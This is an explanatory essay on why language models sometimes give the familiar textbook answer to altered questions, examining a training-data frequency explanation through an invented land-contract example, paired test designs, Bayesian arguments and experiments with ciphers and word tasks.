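# Training-data frequency as an explanation for language models giving the textbook answer to altered questions

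## The explanation and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do well on standard exam questions in law and medicine. They do worse when someone changes one fact in a standard question so that a different answer becomes correct. Sometimes they still give the standard answer. One explanation is that the standard question and its answer appeared so often in the text the model learned from that the changed fact has too little influence on the model's answer.

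Here is a simple, invented example from land law. Rosa agrees over the phone to sell Daniel her house in Sacramento for $600,000, then changes her mind, and Daniel sues to enforce the deal. The textbook answer is that he can't, because an oral contract for the sale of land is unenforceable. In the altered version, Rosa sends Daniel a signed letter the day after the call, confirming that she has sold him the house and giving the address and the price. Daniel can now enforce the agreement. A model given the altered version still answers "unenforceable, because contracts for the sale of land must be in writing".

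The model's mistake is to stop at the short form of the rule. California's statute of frauds, the law behind the textbook answer, does not require a written contract. As the Supreme Court of California explained in *Sterling v. Taylor* (2007), a note or memorandum is enough if the person being sued has signed it. The note must identify the subject of the agreement, show that the parties made a contract and state the essential terms with reasonable certainty. The buyer in that case lost because the price he wanted depended on a formula that his note gave only as "approx.", which is why Rosa's letter names a plain figure. The New York statute, as printed in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Obligations Law*, has much the same rule. It also lets courts enforce a deal that the parties have partly carried out, which gives a question writer a second way to change the answer. In England,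 the contract itself has had to be in writing with both signatures since 1989, so Rosa's letter would not help Daniel there. A question like this therefore has to specify the jurisdiction, because an answer marked wrong may be correct elsewhere.

The phone call without the letter is a *prototypical case*, the standard version of a problem that textbooks, exams and web pages usually present, with its usual answer. The version with the letter is an *altered question*, a prototypical case with a fact changed so that a different answer is correct. *Answer override* means giving the prototypical answer to an altered question even though the prompt states the changed fact. The *frequency explanation* is the claim that answer override happens because the prototypical case and its answer appeared frequently in the training data.

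Rosa and Daniel are made up, but language models do make this error. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, the puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. Several models gave the famous answer, "switch", which is wrong in the altered version.

### What a model learns from, and in what order

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first, the model's predictions of what comes next are more or less random. The training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text until likely continuations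 such as "right", "around" and "back" get high probabilities. This is next-word prediction, or more exactly *autoregressive training*, in which a model is trained to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. The procedure rewards only good predictions of the next token. A page that gives the short form of the land rule therefore counts for as much as a page of the same length that gives the exception, and there are probably many more pages that give the short form.

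OpenAI stresses that a model keeps no copies of its training sentences, only adjusted parameters. Models can still reproduce popular text almost word for word. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 40% of some well-known riddles, and the models completed a number of them nearly verbatim.

The *pretraining corpus* is the text used in the first and by far the longest stage of training. Most companies do not publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn largely from web pages and academic PDFs. The models then go through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a stage that trains them to handle long documents.

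Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. For Olmo 3 it has three parts:

- Supervised finetuning, in which the model learns from example answers to instructions. This is still next-token prediction, but on a small and carefully chosen set of texts.
- Preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward strengthens the good ones. Where the reward is for reaching correct answers after writing out intermediate steps, the name here is *reasoning training*.

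Pretraining is far larger than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, so its pretraining was about 130 times as large. For SmolLM3, another model with published figures, the ratio is above 200. This difference is one reason to look to pretraining first when a model makes an odd mistake. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the main source of the frequency explanation, McCoy, Yao and colleagues conjecture that next-word prediction shapes a model's basic nature more than instruction tuning does because it goes on for so much longer. They call this a reasonable starting point and leave instruction tuning for later work. It is only a starting point, because a token count does not measure how much each token changes the model, and post-training comes last and aims directly at how the model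 answers questions. The stages also overlap in content, since Olmo 3's developers put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining.

### How to tell override from ordinary error

If a model gets the question about Rosa's letter wrong, that alone shows very little. The model may be bad at contract law, in which case familiarity with a similar case didn't cause the error. A right answer to the phone-call version also shows little, since the model could have either worked it out or recalled it.

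Fascendini and colleagues make the same point with riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. This is possible because Friday is his horse's name. A correct answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned or remembered, because the riddle and its solution are all over the internet. So they wrote a version of each riddle without the trick. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

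A *paired design* is a test that gives a model both the original and the altered question. It counts an error as override only if the model solves the original and its wrong answer to the altered question is the original's answer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, a benchmark of paired medical cases, write the condition as a formula:

f(original) = y and f(altered) = y

Here f is the model's diagnosis and y is the correct diagnosis for the original case, which is wrong for the altered case. The main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, is the number of pairs that meet this condition divided by the number of pairs in which the model solved the original.

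The choice of denominator matters, as a made-up example shows. A model is tested on 100 pairs and solves 80 of the originals. On the altered versions of those 80, it is right 50 times, repeats the original diagnosis 20 times and names a third disease 10 times. The override rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The 10 third-disease answers are mistakes, but a pull towards the familiar diagnosis does not explain them. The 20 pairs with an unsolved original are excluded because the model never showed that it knew the familiar answer. A plain error rate on the altered cases would count the third-disease answers, and any errors on the 20 excluded pairs, together with the overrides.

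Checking whether a model can answer the original question also guards against the opposite mistake of crediting it with careful reading when it had nothing to recall. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a statement that the capital of Poland is London followed by a question about Poland's capital. When the facts were about who wrote a book, some small models nearly always followed the prompt, but they could not name the writer even without the contradiction.

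The land example shows a limit of testing with pairs. It has only two possible answers, so any wrong answer to the altered question is automatically the original's answer. A model that guessed at random would solve about half the originals, fail the altered versions of about half of those, and score an override rate of about 50% without knowing any law. Questions with many possible answers, like the 49 diseases in *MedEinst*, largely avoid this problem. For two-answer questions, a tester needs to compare the rate with chance or look at the reasons the model gives.

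The other limit is that the model may not have learned the exception. A model that had never learned that a signed memorandum is enough would answer "unenforceable" both times, just like a model that had learned the exception but failed to apply it. To tell the two apart, one can ask the model whether a signed letter from the seller satisfies the statute of frauds in California. If it answers yes but still answers "unenforceable" for Rosa, there is much stronger evidence that the familiar version is influencing its answer.

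The altered question should also have only one defensible answer. Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept a single answer per item, but they found that some riddles still had an inventive, logical solution after the trick was removed, so they changed the scoring to accept it.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Discussions of answer override tend to run together three claims:

1. Language models are sensitive to how probable a piece of text is.
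2. The frequency of the prototypical case in the training data causes answer override. (This is the frequency explanation itself.)
3. The frequency explanation accounts for the errors that models make on professional questions.

Sensitivity to probability is the easiest to show. An experimenter needs a task with a fixed procedure and one correct answer, and has to vary only probability. This can be *output probability*, how likely a piece of text is apart from the question it answers, or *task frequency*, how often a kind of task appears in training text. McCoy and colleagues tested both with ciphers, word reversal, counting and similar exercises. They found, for instance, that GPT-4 decoded a cipher more reliably when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence. They predict only that X is harder than Y for a language model, not that a model cannot do X.

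Their argument for expecting such effects uses two terms from probability theory. The *prior* is how probable an answer is before a given fact is considered, and the *likelihood* is how probable that fact is if the answer is right. In the land example, the prior favours "unenforceable" once the words "over the phone" and "house" have appeared, and the letter's likelihood has to outweigh that prior. McCoy and colleagues do not say that a model computes these two quantities, only that its behaviour should look as if it did.

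The cipher results are not enough to establish the frequency explanation. "Unenforceable" is not more probable English than "enforceable" in the way that a normal sentence is more probable than a scrambled one. If anything in the corpus favours "unenforceable", it must be the pairing of that answer with oral land sales, which output probability does not measure. A cipher also has no famous wrong answer that could replace the right one. So a model could be sensitive to probability on every task that McCoy and colleagues tried and still read Rosa's letter correctly.

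Evidence for the frequency explanation has to connect override to what was in the corpus. The usual first step is to compute *co-occurrence counts*, which record how often two expressions, such as a symptom and a diagnosis, appear near each other. The explanation gains some support if override is more common where the counts are higher. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) reported a pattern of this kind for countries and their capitals, though Fouilhé and colleagues found that it disappears in some newer models. But a match between counts and behaviour can mislead. In *Counting Clues* (2025), a simple counting method was about as accurate on diagnosis questions as language models trained on the same text, yet the models appeared to reach their answers differently. A match can also reflect other differences, because frequent cases tend to be simpler than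 rare ones and people write about them more clearly.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which researchers pick test questions on which the model shows the behaviour, find the training documents that might be responsible, edit them, and retrain from a saved copy of the model. For the land example, this would mean finding the pages that pair oral land sales with "unenforceable", removing different proportions of them, and asking both of Rosa's questions again after each run. Some of these pages would need to stay, because deleting them all might make the model fail the original question too. If override became rarer while the model still solved the original, frequency would be a cause, though not necessarily the only one. Nadkarni and colleagues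 count any measurable change after a controlled edit as a causal effect, even if much of the behaviour remains.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a similar experiment. It varied how often further training paired people with institutions, while keeping the number of sentences per person and the test prompts the same. The models' later choices between two people changed with the frequency of the pairing, strongly in one model and weakly in another. This is causal evidence, but it concerns added training rather than the original corpus. Also, both people in the test prompt had the same institution in their biographies, so that clue did not favor either one. Answer override requires a much stronger effect, because frequency must outweigh a fact that does determine the answer.

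To support the claim about professional questions, someone has to find override in paired questions from the profession, show that it rises with the frequency of the prototypical case, and work out what share of the errors it accounts for. *MedEinst* can detect override without showing that frequency in the training text caused it. Chen and colleagues kept only cases in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival had almost equal probabilities in their source data, so that the prior alone could not settle the diagnosis. A model that repeats the original diagnosis on such a pair has overridden the changed symptom. But the probabilities in a medical dataset are not counts from a pretraining corpus, so the cause is still open. The model may also have missed the symptom, or never learned what it means.

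## How next-word training can let a frequent answer outweigh a stated fact

Autoregressive training lowers one number, the average negative log probability of the next token. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token N | all earlier tokens)]

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a token's loss is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. The average of these losses is usually called *cross-entropy loss*. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it as a common measure for comparing different developers' models, because he thinks most of their intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

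The training loss is an average over every token in the corpus, so a frequent pattern contributes more terms to it. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) express the loss as a sum of each word's average loss, weighted by that word's share of the text. In their small models, the 2,500 most common words accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss. Chung and Kim then enlarged the vocabulary, the list of tokens a model can use, from 24,000 to 196,000. The loss on the 2,500 common words fell by about 0.1, while the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4. The overall loss still fell, from 3.179 to 3.136, so a change can improve the average while making a model worse at rare words. These figures are for single words, but the same weighting applies to much larger patterns, such as a legal problem.

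In the land contract example, suppose a corpus has 41,000 passages in which someone agrees orally to sell land and the buyer sues. The agreement is unenforceable in 40,000 of them and enforceable in 1,000. A model that starts by giving "unenforceable" and "enforceable" a 50% probability each has a loss of 0.69 on every passage. The "unenforceable" passages therefore contribute 40 times as much to the total loss as the others, and the first adjustments mostly push the model towards "unenforceable".

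That pressure lasts only until the model has learned the overall ratio and assigns "unenforceable" a probability of about 98%. Each common passage then adds only 0.025 to the loss, or about 990 for all 40,000. Each of the other 1,000 adds 3.7, or about 3,700 in total. Most of the remaining loss comes from these rare passages, and the model can reduce it only by finding something that distinguishes them, such as a signed letter.

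Experiments on the order of learning are consistent with this explanation. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), models learned common tokens early and rare ones substantially later. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) also reports that models learn more frequent pieces of data before rarer ones. The model learns the common answer first, and whether it comes to know the exception as well depends on how much it later learns about it.

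### The argument from Bayes' rule

McCoy and colleagues describe a language model's problem as finding the output with the highest probability given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so the output that maximises P(output | input) also maximises P(input | output) × P(output), the likelihood times the prior.

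The prior can affect a model's answer even when a task has only one correct answer. In deciphering, only one message could have produced a given piece of cipher text, so every other message should have a likelihood of zero, which rules it out whatever its prior. But a neural network rarely learns a probability of exactly zero. If it has learned the likelihood imperfectly, several candidates keep a nonzero likelihood, and the prior helps to decide between them. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to favour probable text even in deciphering, and they found this effect.

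The equation describes the problem, but a model may solve it without computing the equation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and afterwards the model approximates the answers of Bayes' rule without applying it.

For an altered question, it helps to split the input into the familiar facts and the changed fact:

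P(answer | familiar facts, changed fact) ∝ P(changed fact | answer, familiar facts) × P(answer | familiar facts)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior here is the probability of the answer given the familiar facts alone. With two possible answers, the rule is easiest to use when written in odds. The odds after reading the changed fact equal the odds before it times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the changed fact is under one answer than under the other.

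### Rosa's letter in numbers

In the invented corpus, the prior odds are 40 to 1 in favor of "unenforceable". Suppose that 520 of the 41,000 passages mention a signed letter from the seller. The letter appears in 500 of the 1,000 enforceable cases, or half, but in only 20 of the 40,000 unenforceable ones, or one in 2,000, perhaps because the letter left out the price. The letter is therefore 1,000 times as likely to appear if the agreement is enforceable.

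A model may have learned this ratio fully, partly or not at all:

| Learned strength of the letter, in favour of "enforceable" | Odds of "unenforceable" to "enforceable" | Probability of "unenforceable" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 25 | 4% | Enforceable (correct) |
| 100 to 1 | 1 to 2.5 | 29% | Enforceable (correct) |
| 10 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | Unenforceable (wrong) |
| 1 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 98% | Unenforceable (wrong) |

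The first row shows what a perfect next-word predictor would do. It could reach that result without Bayes' rule, using only the 520 passages with a letter, because 500 of them end in "enforceable". So a perfect predictor would still answer Rosa's question correctly after training on a corpus where the textbook answer is 40 times as common as the other answer. (It would get the answer wrong if most of the passages about such letters misstated the law, but then the problem would be errors in the text.) Frequency alone therefore can't explain answer override. The model must also give the changed fact too little weight.

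In the third row, the letter cuts the probability of "unenforceable" from 98% to 80%, but the model still gives the wrong answer. A test that records only final answers can't distinguish this model from one that the letter didn't affect, though a tester with access to the probabilities could.

The table also shows how easily the explanation can fit any result. We can attribute a correct answer to the model having learned the fact well and a wrong answer to the prior being too strong, but nobody knows either quantity for a real legal question. The argument does predict that if a model has learned the changed facts in two altered questions equally well, the textbook answer should override the changed fact more often in the question whose prototypical case is more frequent in the training data.

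### Why the fact might get too little weight

The simplest reason is that altered versions are rare. In the invented corpus, only about one passage in 80 mentions the letter, and many real altered questions probably have no close match in the training text. If models learn rare material late, some of it will be only partly learned when training stops.

There is good evidence that today's models don't predict text perfectly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026 the loss, a measure of prediction error, has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. It could not keep falling if the models already predicted perfectly. But the measurements are for code, and an average can't show which facts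 a model still underweights.

Rarity is a weaker reason than it first seems, because a model can also learn the effect of a letter like Rosa's from passages on contracts other than oral land sales, such as guarantees and leases, where signed letters also make deals binding. A model that has learned the general point could apply it to a combination it has rarely or never seen.

Another possible reason is that the edit is short and everything around it matches the familiar case. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both rarity and length by training models from scratch on statements made of random tokens. A large group and a small group of statements shared a stretch of wording, and a few distinctive tokens determined the correct ending. They prompted the models with statements from the small group and counted how often the models produced the large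 group's ending. They divided this by how often the models completed the large group's statements correctly, much as a paired design does.

The wrong ending became more common as the large group grew from 2 to 100 times the size of the small one. It also became more common as the distinctive tokens made up less of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues measure this by dividing the length of the whole prompt by the length of its distinctive part, so a 100-token question would score 20 if the changed fact took up five tokens and 100 if it took up one. Both effects were logarithmic, so going from a ratio of 10 to 100 added about as much as going from 1 to 10.

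This experiment gives some of the most direct support for the explanation, because the researchers controlled the frequencies and the training data contained no false statements from which the models could have copied the wrong ending. But random tokens have no meaning outside the experiment, so these models, unlike commercial ones, had no other passages from which to learn what the distinctive part implied.

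Zhang and colleagues also give an example from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When asked about a dead cat placed in the box from Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat may be alive or dead, the model correctly gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. When a longer description listed "a dead cat" among the contents of the box, it gave 50%, which is answer override. Both prompts contained the same changed fact, but this is only one pair of prompts, and the longer one also resembles the usual version more closely.

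### How much weight models give the prior

Bayes' rule gives the prior full weight. If a model gave it less, a weakly learned fact might still outweigh it. Two recent papers estimated this weight as an exponent on the prior, where 1 is full weight and 0 is none.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the simplest kind of prior, how often each token occurs in text. They found that models store these frequencies along a single direction in the final layer, the part that turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Their formula is

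P(token | context) ∝ (frequency of the token)^λ × (support from the context)

The exponent λ (lambda) changes with the prompt. It is lower after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after "In this world, we can find the", because the first phrase narrows what can follow. On Wikipedia articles, λ fell as a passage went on and jumped back up where the researchers had spliced in a different article. When they shuffled the tokens, λ stayed high. In one model with 70 billion parameters, λ became negative, meaning the model lowered the probability of common words.

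The researchers also reduced λ to 65% of its normal value in a small Llama model, and its errors on school mathematics problems fell by 14%. In one problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party, the model had originally written "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and so left the host out of the count. The word "invited", which led to the right count, already had a probability of 16%, but more common tokens ranked above it until λ was lowered. This is a small example of a frequent continuation ranking above one that the context supported.

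The result is less solid across models. All nine models Liu and colleagues tested did better at their best setting, but picking the best of several settings tends to show some gain anyway, and only two of the gains were statistically significant. A comma is also very different from a textbook answer. "Unenforceable" is a rare word, so a prior over single tokens would do little to favour it. The experiment makes it more plausible that models have something like a prior, but doesn't show that they have one for whole legal cases.

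Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probability a model assigned to each answer to a problem, before and after giving it a message that proposed one, such as a calculator's report. On arithmetic problems, all nine models gave their earlier preferences a weight between 0.20 and 0.65. The weight was higher when a user proposed the answer than when a tool reported the same number.

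In Rosa's case, a weight of 0.65 would shrink prior odds of 40 to 1 to about 11 to 1, and a letter with a learned strength of 10 to 1 would almost cancel them. With a weight of 0.20, the prior odds would shrink to about 2 to 1, and the letter would easily outweigh them.

The numbers don't carry over directly, because a calculator's report states an answer, while Rosa's letter states a fact to which the model must apply the rule. The models also weren't using the prompt carefully. On one set of logic problems, they later adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. Still, the results rule out a simple version of the frequency explanation in which models always give too little weight to what the prompt states, because they sometimes give it too much. The explanation needs the narrower claim that models give too little weight to facts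 when they have to work out how those facts affect the answer.

### The latent key-task model

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a formal model with a theorem. It starts from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which treats a language model as inferring a hidden concept behind its prompt. The 2021 paper assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly, which would make it the perfect predictor in the first row of the table. Hu and colleagues therefore need something more to produce override.

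Their model has two hidden steps. A *key* is a noticeable feature of the prompt, such as a word or a pattern, that indicates what the prompt is asking for. A *task* is the kind of problem that the model then sets about solving. The language model picks out a key, retrieves a task that goes with it, and generates an answer. A key and its task together form a path. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the paths:

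P(answer | prompt) = sum over paths of P(path | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, path)

Each path has a prior, calculated from the training text by multiplying two fractions. The first is the fraction of all key occurrences that are of that path's key, and the second is the fraction of that key's occurrences that are paired with the task.

In one example from Hu and colleagues, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models answer that the person should walk. The key "50 metres" leads to the common task of choosing how to travel a short distance, while the key "car wash" leads to the task of checking what the job requires, which is a car. They call following the first key instead of the second *key selection bias*. In *task retrieval bias*, a key brings up the wrong relation because that relation dominates text about the key. For example, a description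 of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity may still lead to Einstein.

Rosa's case looks like key selection. The shortcut key is the oral sale of a house, which calls for applying the writing requirement, while the correct key is the signed letter, which calls for checking whether the letter is a sufficient memorandum.

The theorem compares one shortcut path with one correct path and rests on three assumptions:

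1. Only the two candidate keys matter, and the prompt does not change their odds relative to each other.
2. The same holds for the two tasks, once the model has settled on a key.
3. Each path leads almost entirely to its own answer, and the shortcut path is at least as confident in its answer as the correct path is in its own.

The conclusion is that

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (prior of shortcut path / prior of correct path) × (confidence of shortcut path / confidence of correct path) ≳ 1

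where ≳ means "is at least approximately". In other words, the model prefers the shortcut answer.

In the proof, Hu and colleagues write the odds between the paths as the odds between the keys multiplied by the odds between the tasks. The first two assumptions let them replace both with ratios of training frequencies, apart from a bounded factor that they absorb into the approximation. The third assumption lets them go from paths to answers. Both ratios are at least 1, the first because they define the shortcut as the more frequent path and the second because they assume it is at least 1.

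The first assumption therefore already contains much of the conclusion. If the prompt can't change the odds between the two keys, the letter has a likelihood ratio of 1, as in the last row of the table, and the odds stay at 40 to 1 however decisive the letter is in law. The theorem shows that a model will follow frequency if the changed fact doesn't affect the odds, which is hardly in doubt, but it doesn't explain why the fact would have no effect.

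Hu and colleagues use the assumption to describe cases where the two keys rarely appeared together in training, so the model never learned how one affects the importance of the other. They say that when the keys did appear together, the model can learn which one matters in a given context and may avoid the error.

This account is sensible, but it fits the car wash much better than the land contract. People seldom discuss short walks and car washes in the same passage, but the contract and the "note or memorandum" appear in the same sentence of California's statute of frauds, and textbook chapters on the statute cover both. The same is probably true of many professional questions, where the changed fact triggers a well-known exception that writers explain next to the rule. If Hu and colleagues are right, override should be less common for such exceptions than for facts that rarely appear near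 the prototypical case. Checking this would require counting how often the familiar facts occur with the changed fact, as well as how often they occur with the usual answer.

They also prove a weaker version in which the prompt has a limited effect. The prompt can multiply the prior of any path by a weight between 1/B and B, where B is at least 1. At most, it can make the correct path B times stronger and the shortcut path B times weaker, which shifts the odds by B². If the shortcut path's prior is more than B² times the correct path's, the shortcut remains more likely. This version also covers cases with several shortcut paths and several correct ones, by adding up the priors on each side.

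With the invented numbers for Rosa, suppose that B² is 10. The prior advantage of 40 is greater, so the odds remain at least 4 to 1 for the wrong answer. If B² is 1,000, the advantage is too small for the theorem to guarantee that the wrong answer stays more likely. The model might still answer incorrectly, because B² is only the most that the prompt could shift the odds.

The weaker version is easier to believe, but like the work of McCoy and colleagues, it leaves the main unknown unresolved. B limits how much use the model can make of the letter, and the theory does not derive B from the training text. Hu and colleagues do not estimate B, and they did not measure the frequencies of any paths. They tested commercial models on TrapQA, a set of questions they wrote to provoke both kinds of error, and the models made both. They describe this as evidence about behaviour, which does not establish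 that an imbalance in training frequency caused each error.

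## Sensitivity to probability in tasks with one correct answer

Some tasks have a fixed procedure and one correct answer, so the probability of the answer shouldn't matter. For example, anyone who can reverse the word order of a normal sentence can do the same with a string of unrelated words. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues used tasks like this to test whether probability still affected two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

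The researchers set eleven tasks, most of which can be solved with a simple procedure. The models had to reverse lists of words, count, sort, form acronyms, multiply, apply a formula, translate to and from Pig Latin, and encode and decode ciphers. The clearest exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which requires memory. Because many of the tasks involve single letters and models read tokens rather than individual letters, the researchers also tested both models on spelling, and both scored over 99%.

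Many of the experiments use a shift cipher known as rot-13. It replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use it online to hide spoilers.

To vary the probability of the text, McCoy and colleagues made three sets of 100 sentences:

- High probability: sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
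- Medium probability: the same sentences with some words swapped for grammatical but unlikely ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Low probability: the medium sentences with every word shuffled except the first and last, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

They estimated the probabilities with GPT-2, an older language model. For the decoding test, they also checked that the enciphered text was about equally probable across the three sets, so that only the answers differed in probability.

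### Likely and unlikely answers

GPT-4 did better on all five of these tasks when the correct answer was likely text:

| Task | Accuracy, high-probability answer | Accuracy, low-probability answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
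| Forming an acronym from first letters | 76% | 67% |

The article-swapping result is harder to interpret than the others, because the input and the answer contain nearly the same text and their probabilities rise and fall together. Further tests suggested that the answer's probability mattered more than the input's.

Shuffled sentences are also ungrammatical, which may account for part of the gap in the first four rows. The acronym task avoids this problem because its answers are single words, such as "stopped" and the much rarer "gamelin". The effect is much smaller in that task, though still statistically significant.

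When the models counted words or letters, their accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is in web text than with its size. For GPT-4 counting words, the correlations were 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size. GPT-4 also correctly counted 30 letters in one list but answered 30 for a list of 29. The models did better on common numbers than on their less common neighbours, even when the two groups had the same average size.

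### Common and rare tasks

The second set of experiments compared tasks that need much the same skill but differ in how often people write about them. These are GPT-4's results:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | Decoding a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 39% | Translating into "Boar Etruscan", an invented version with a different ending | 13% |
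| Using the most common variant of Pig Latin | 42% | Using a rare variant | 23% |
| Joining the first letters of words | 76% | Joining the second letters | 3% |
| Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | Applying an arbitrary formula, (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 80% | Sorting them in reverse | 32% |

The cipher results are hard to explain by difficulty. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored under 3% on every shift except 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in C4, a public collection of web text. However, 13 is by far the most common of the three, and GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4's training text has a different mix of documents from C4. They had no access to that text, so they estimated all their frequencies from other collections.

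Sorting is a good check on whether the rare tasks are simply harder. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, scoring 82% and 80%. Reversal itself therefore doesn't seem to have made the reverse alphabetical task difficult.

A low score on a rare task doesn't necessarily mean override, though. For an input of 328, the arbitrary formula gives 490.2 and the Celsius formula gives 622.4, but GPT-4 answered 457.6, which matches neither.

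One of the Pig Latin examples looks more like override. The variants differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another public dataset, "-way" appears in 68 descriptions of Pig Latin, "-ay" in 46, "-yay" in 26 and "-hay" in 8. The prompt named the variant and gave an example, but when the researchers asked for "-yay" or "-hay", GPT-4 used the more common "-ay" and wrote "inay" and "artay". When they asked for "-say", which doesn't appear in the Pile at all, it wrote "inay" again but got "ofsay" and "artsay" right. GPT-4 used "-ay" instead of the requested ending in all three variants, but on fewer words with "-say", the rarest, which frequency alone doesn't explain.

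### Likely and unlikely inputs

McCoy and colleagues expected the input's probability to matter less than the answer's. A model that has learned how to encode a message can apply the method to a sentence it has never seen. An improbable input should reduce accuracy only if the task requires information that the model could have learned only from that input. The answer's probability should matter whenever the model is at all uncertain about the answer, which is most of the time.

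The results mostly match the prediction. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of the high-probability ones right, 10% of the medium ones and 11% of the low ones. Input probability had no significant effect on its accuracy in reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms, and in counting the effects went in both directions. The birthday task was an expected exception, since a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the people mentioned most often online and 23% of those mentioned least.

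Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving 13 places forward gives the same result as moving 13 places back. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and encoded only 21% of them. Decoding turns gibberish into normal English and encoding does the reverse, so an improbable output seems to be a bigger obstacle than an improbable input.

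### What the wrong answers look like

GPT-4's incorrect decodings are often fluent English. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". With a shift of 10, it turned a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The argument from Bayes' rule predicts such errors for a model that can hardly decode the cipher, because the input barely narrows down the possible messages and the model therefore produces something that is probable in general.

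When GPT-4 can decode most of the text, its errors are smaller and more relevant to altered questions. McCoy and colleagues took high-probability sentences, changed one word in each to a similar-looking word that was grammatical but unlikely, and encoded the results in rot-13. GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in "their names were chanted for security reasons". It also decoded "owl" as "own" in "a bridge of their owl", and "otters" as "others". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer.

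This is the closest laboratory analogue of answer override. The task has a familiar version and a version with one word changed, and models that get the changed version wrong typically give the answer to the familiar one. The cipher text determines every letter of the changed word, so the models had all the information they needed.

These tasks still differ in important ways from answer override questions like Rosa's, where the wrong answer is both well known and a good match for most of the question. The original sentences are probable as English text, but they aren't famous answers that would have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data. Hamlet's speech is famous, but it has nothing to do with the message GPT-4 was decoding.

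Unlike Rosa's signed letter confirming a sale, the altered sentences could also pass for mistakes. McCoy and colleagues point out that this tendency is useful when it corrects typos, and a person might well take "a bridge of their owl" for one.

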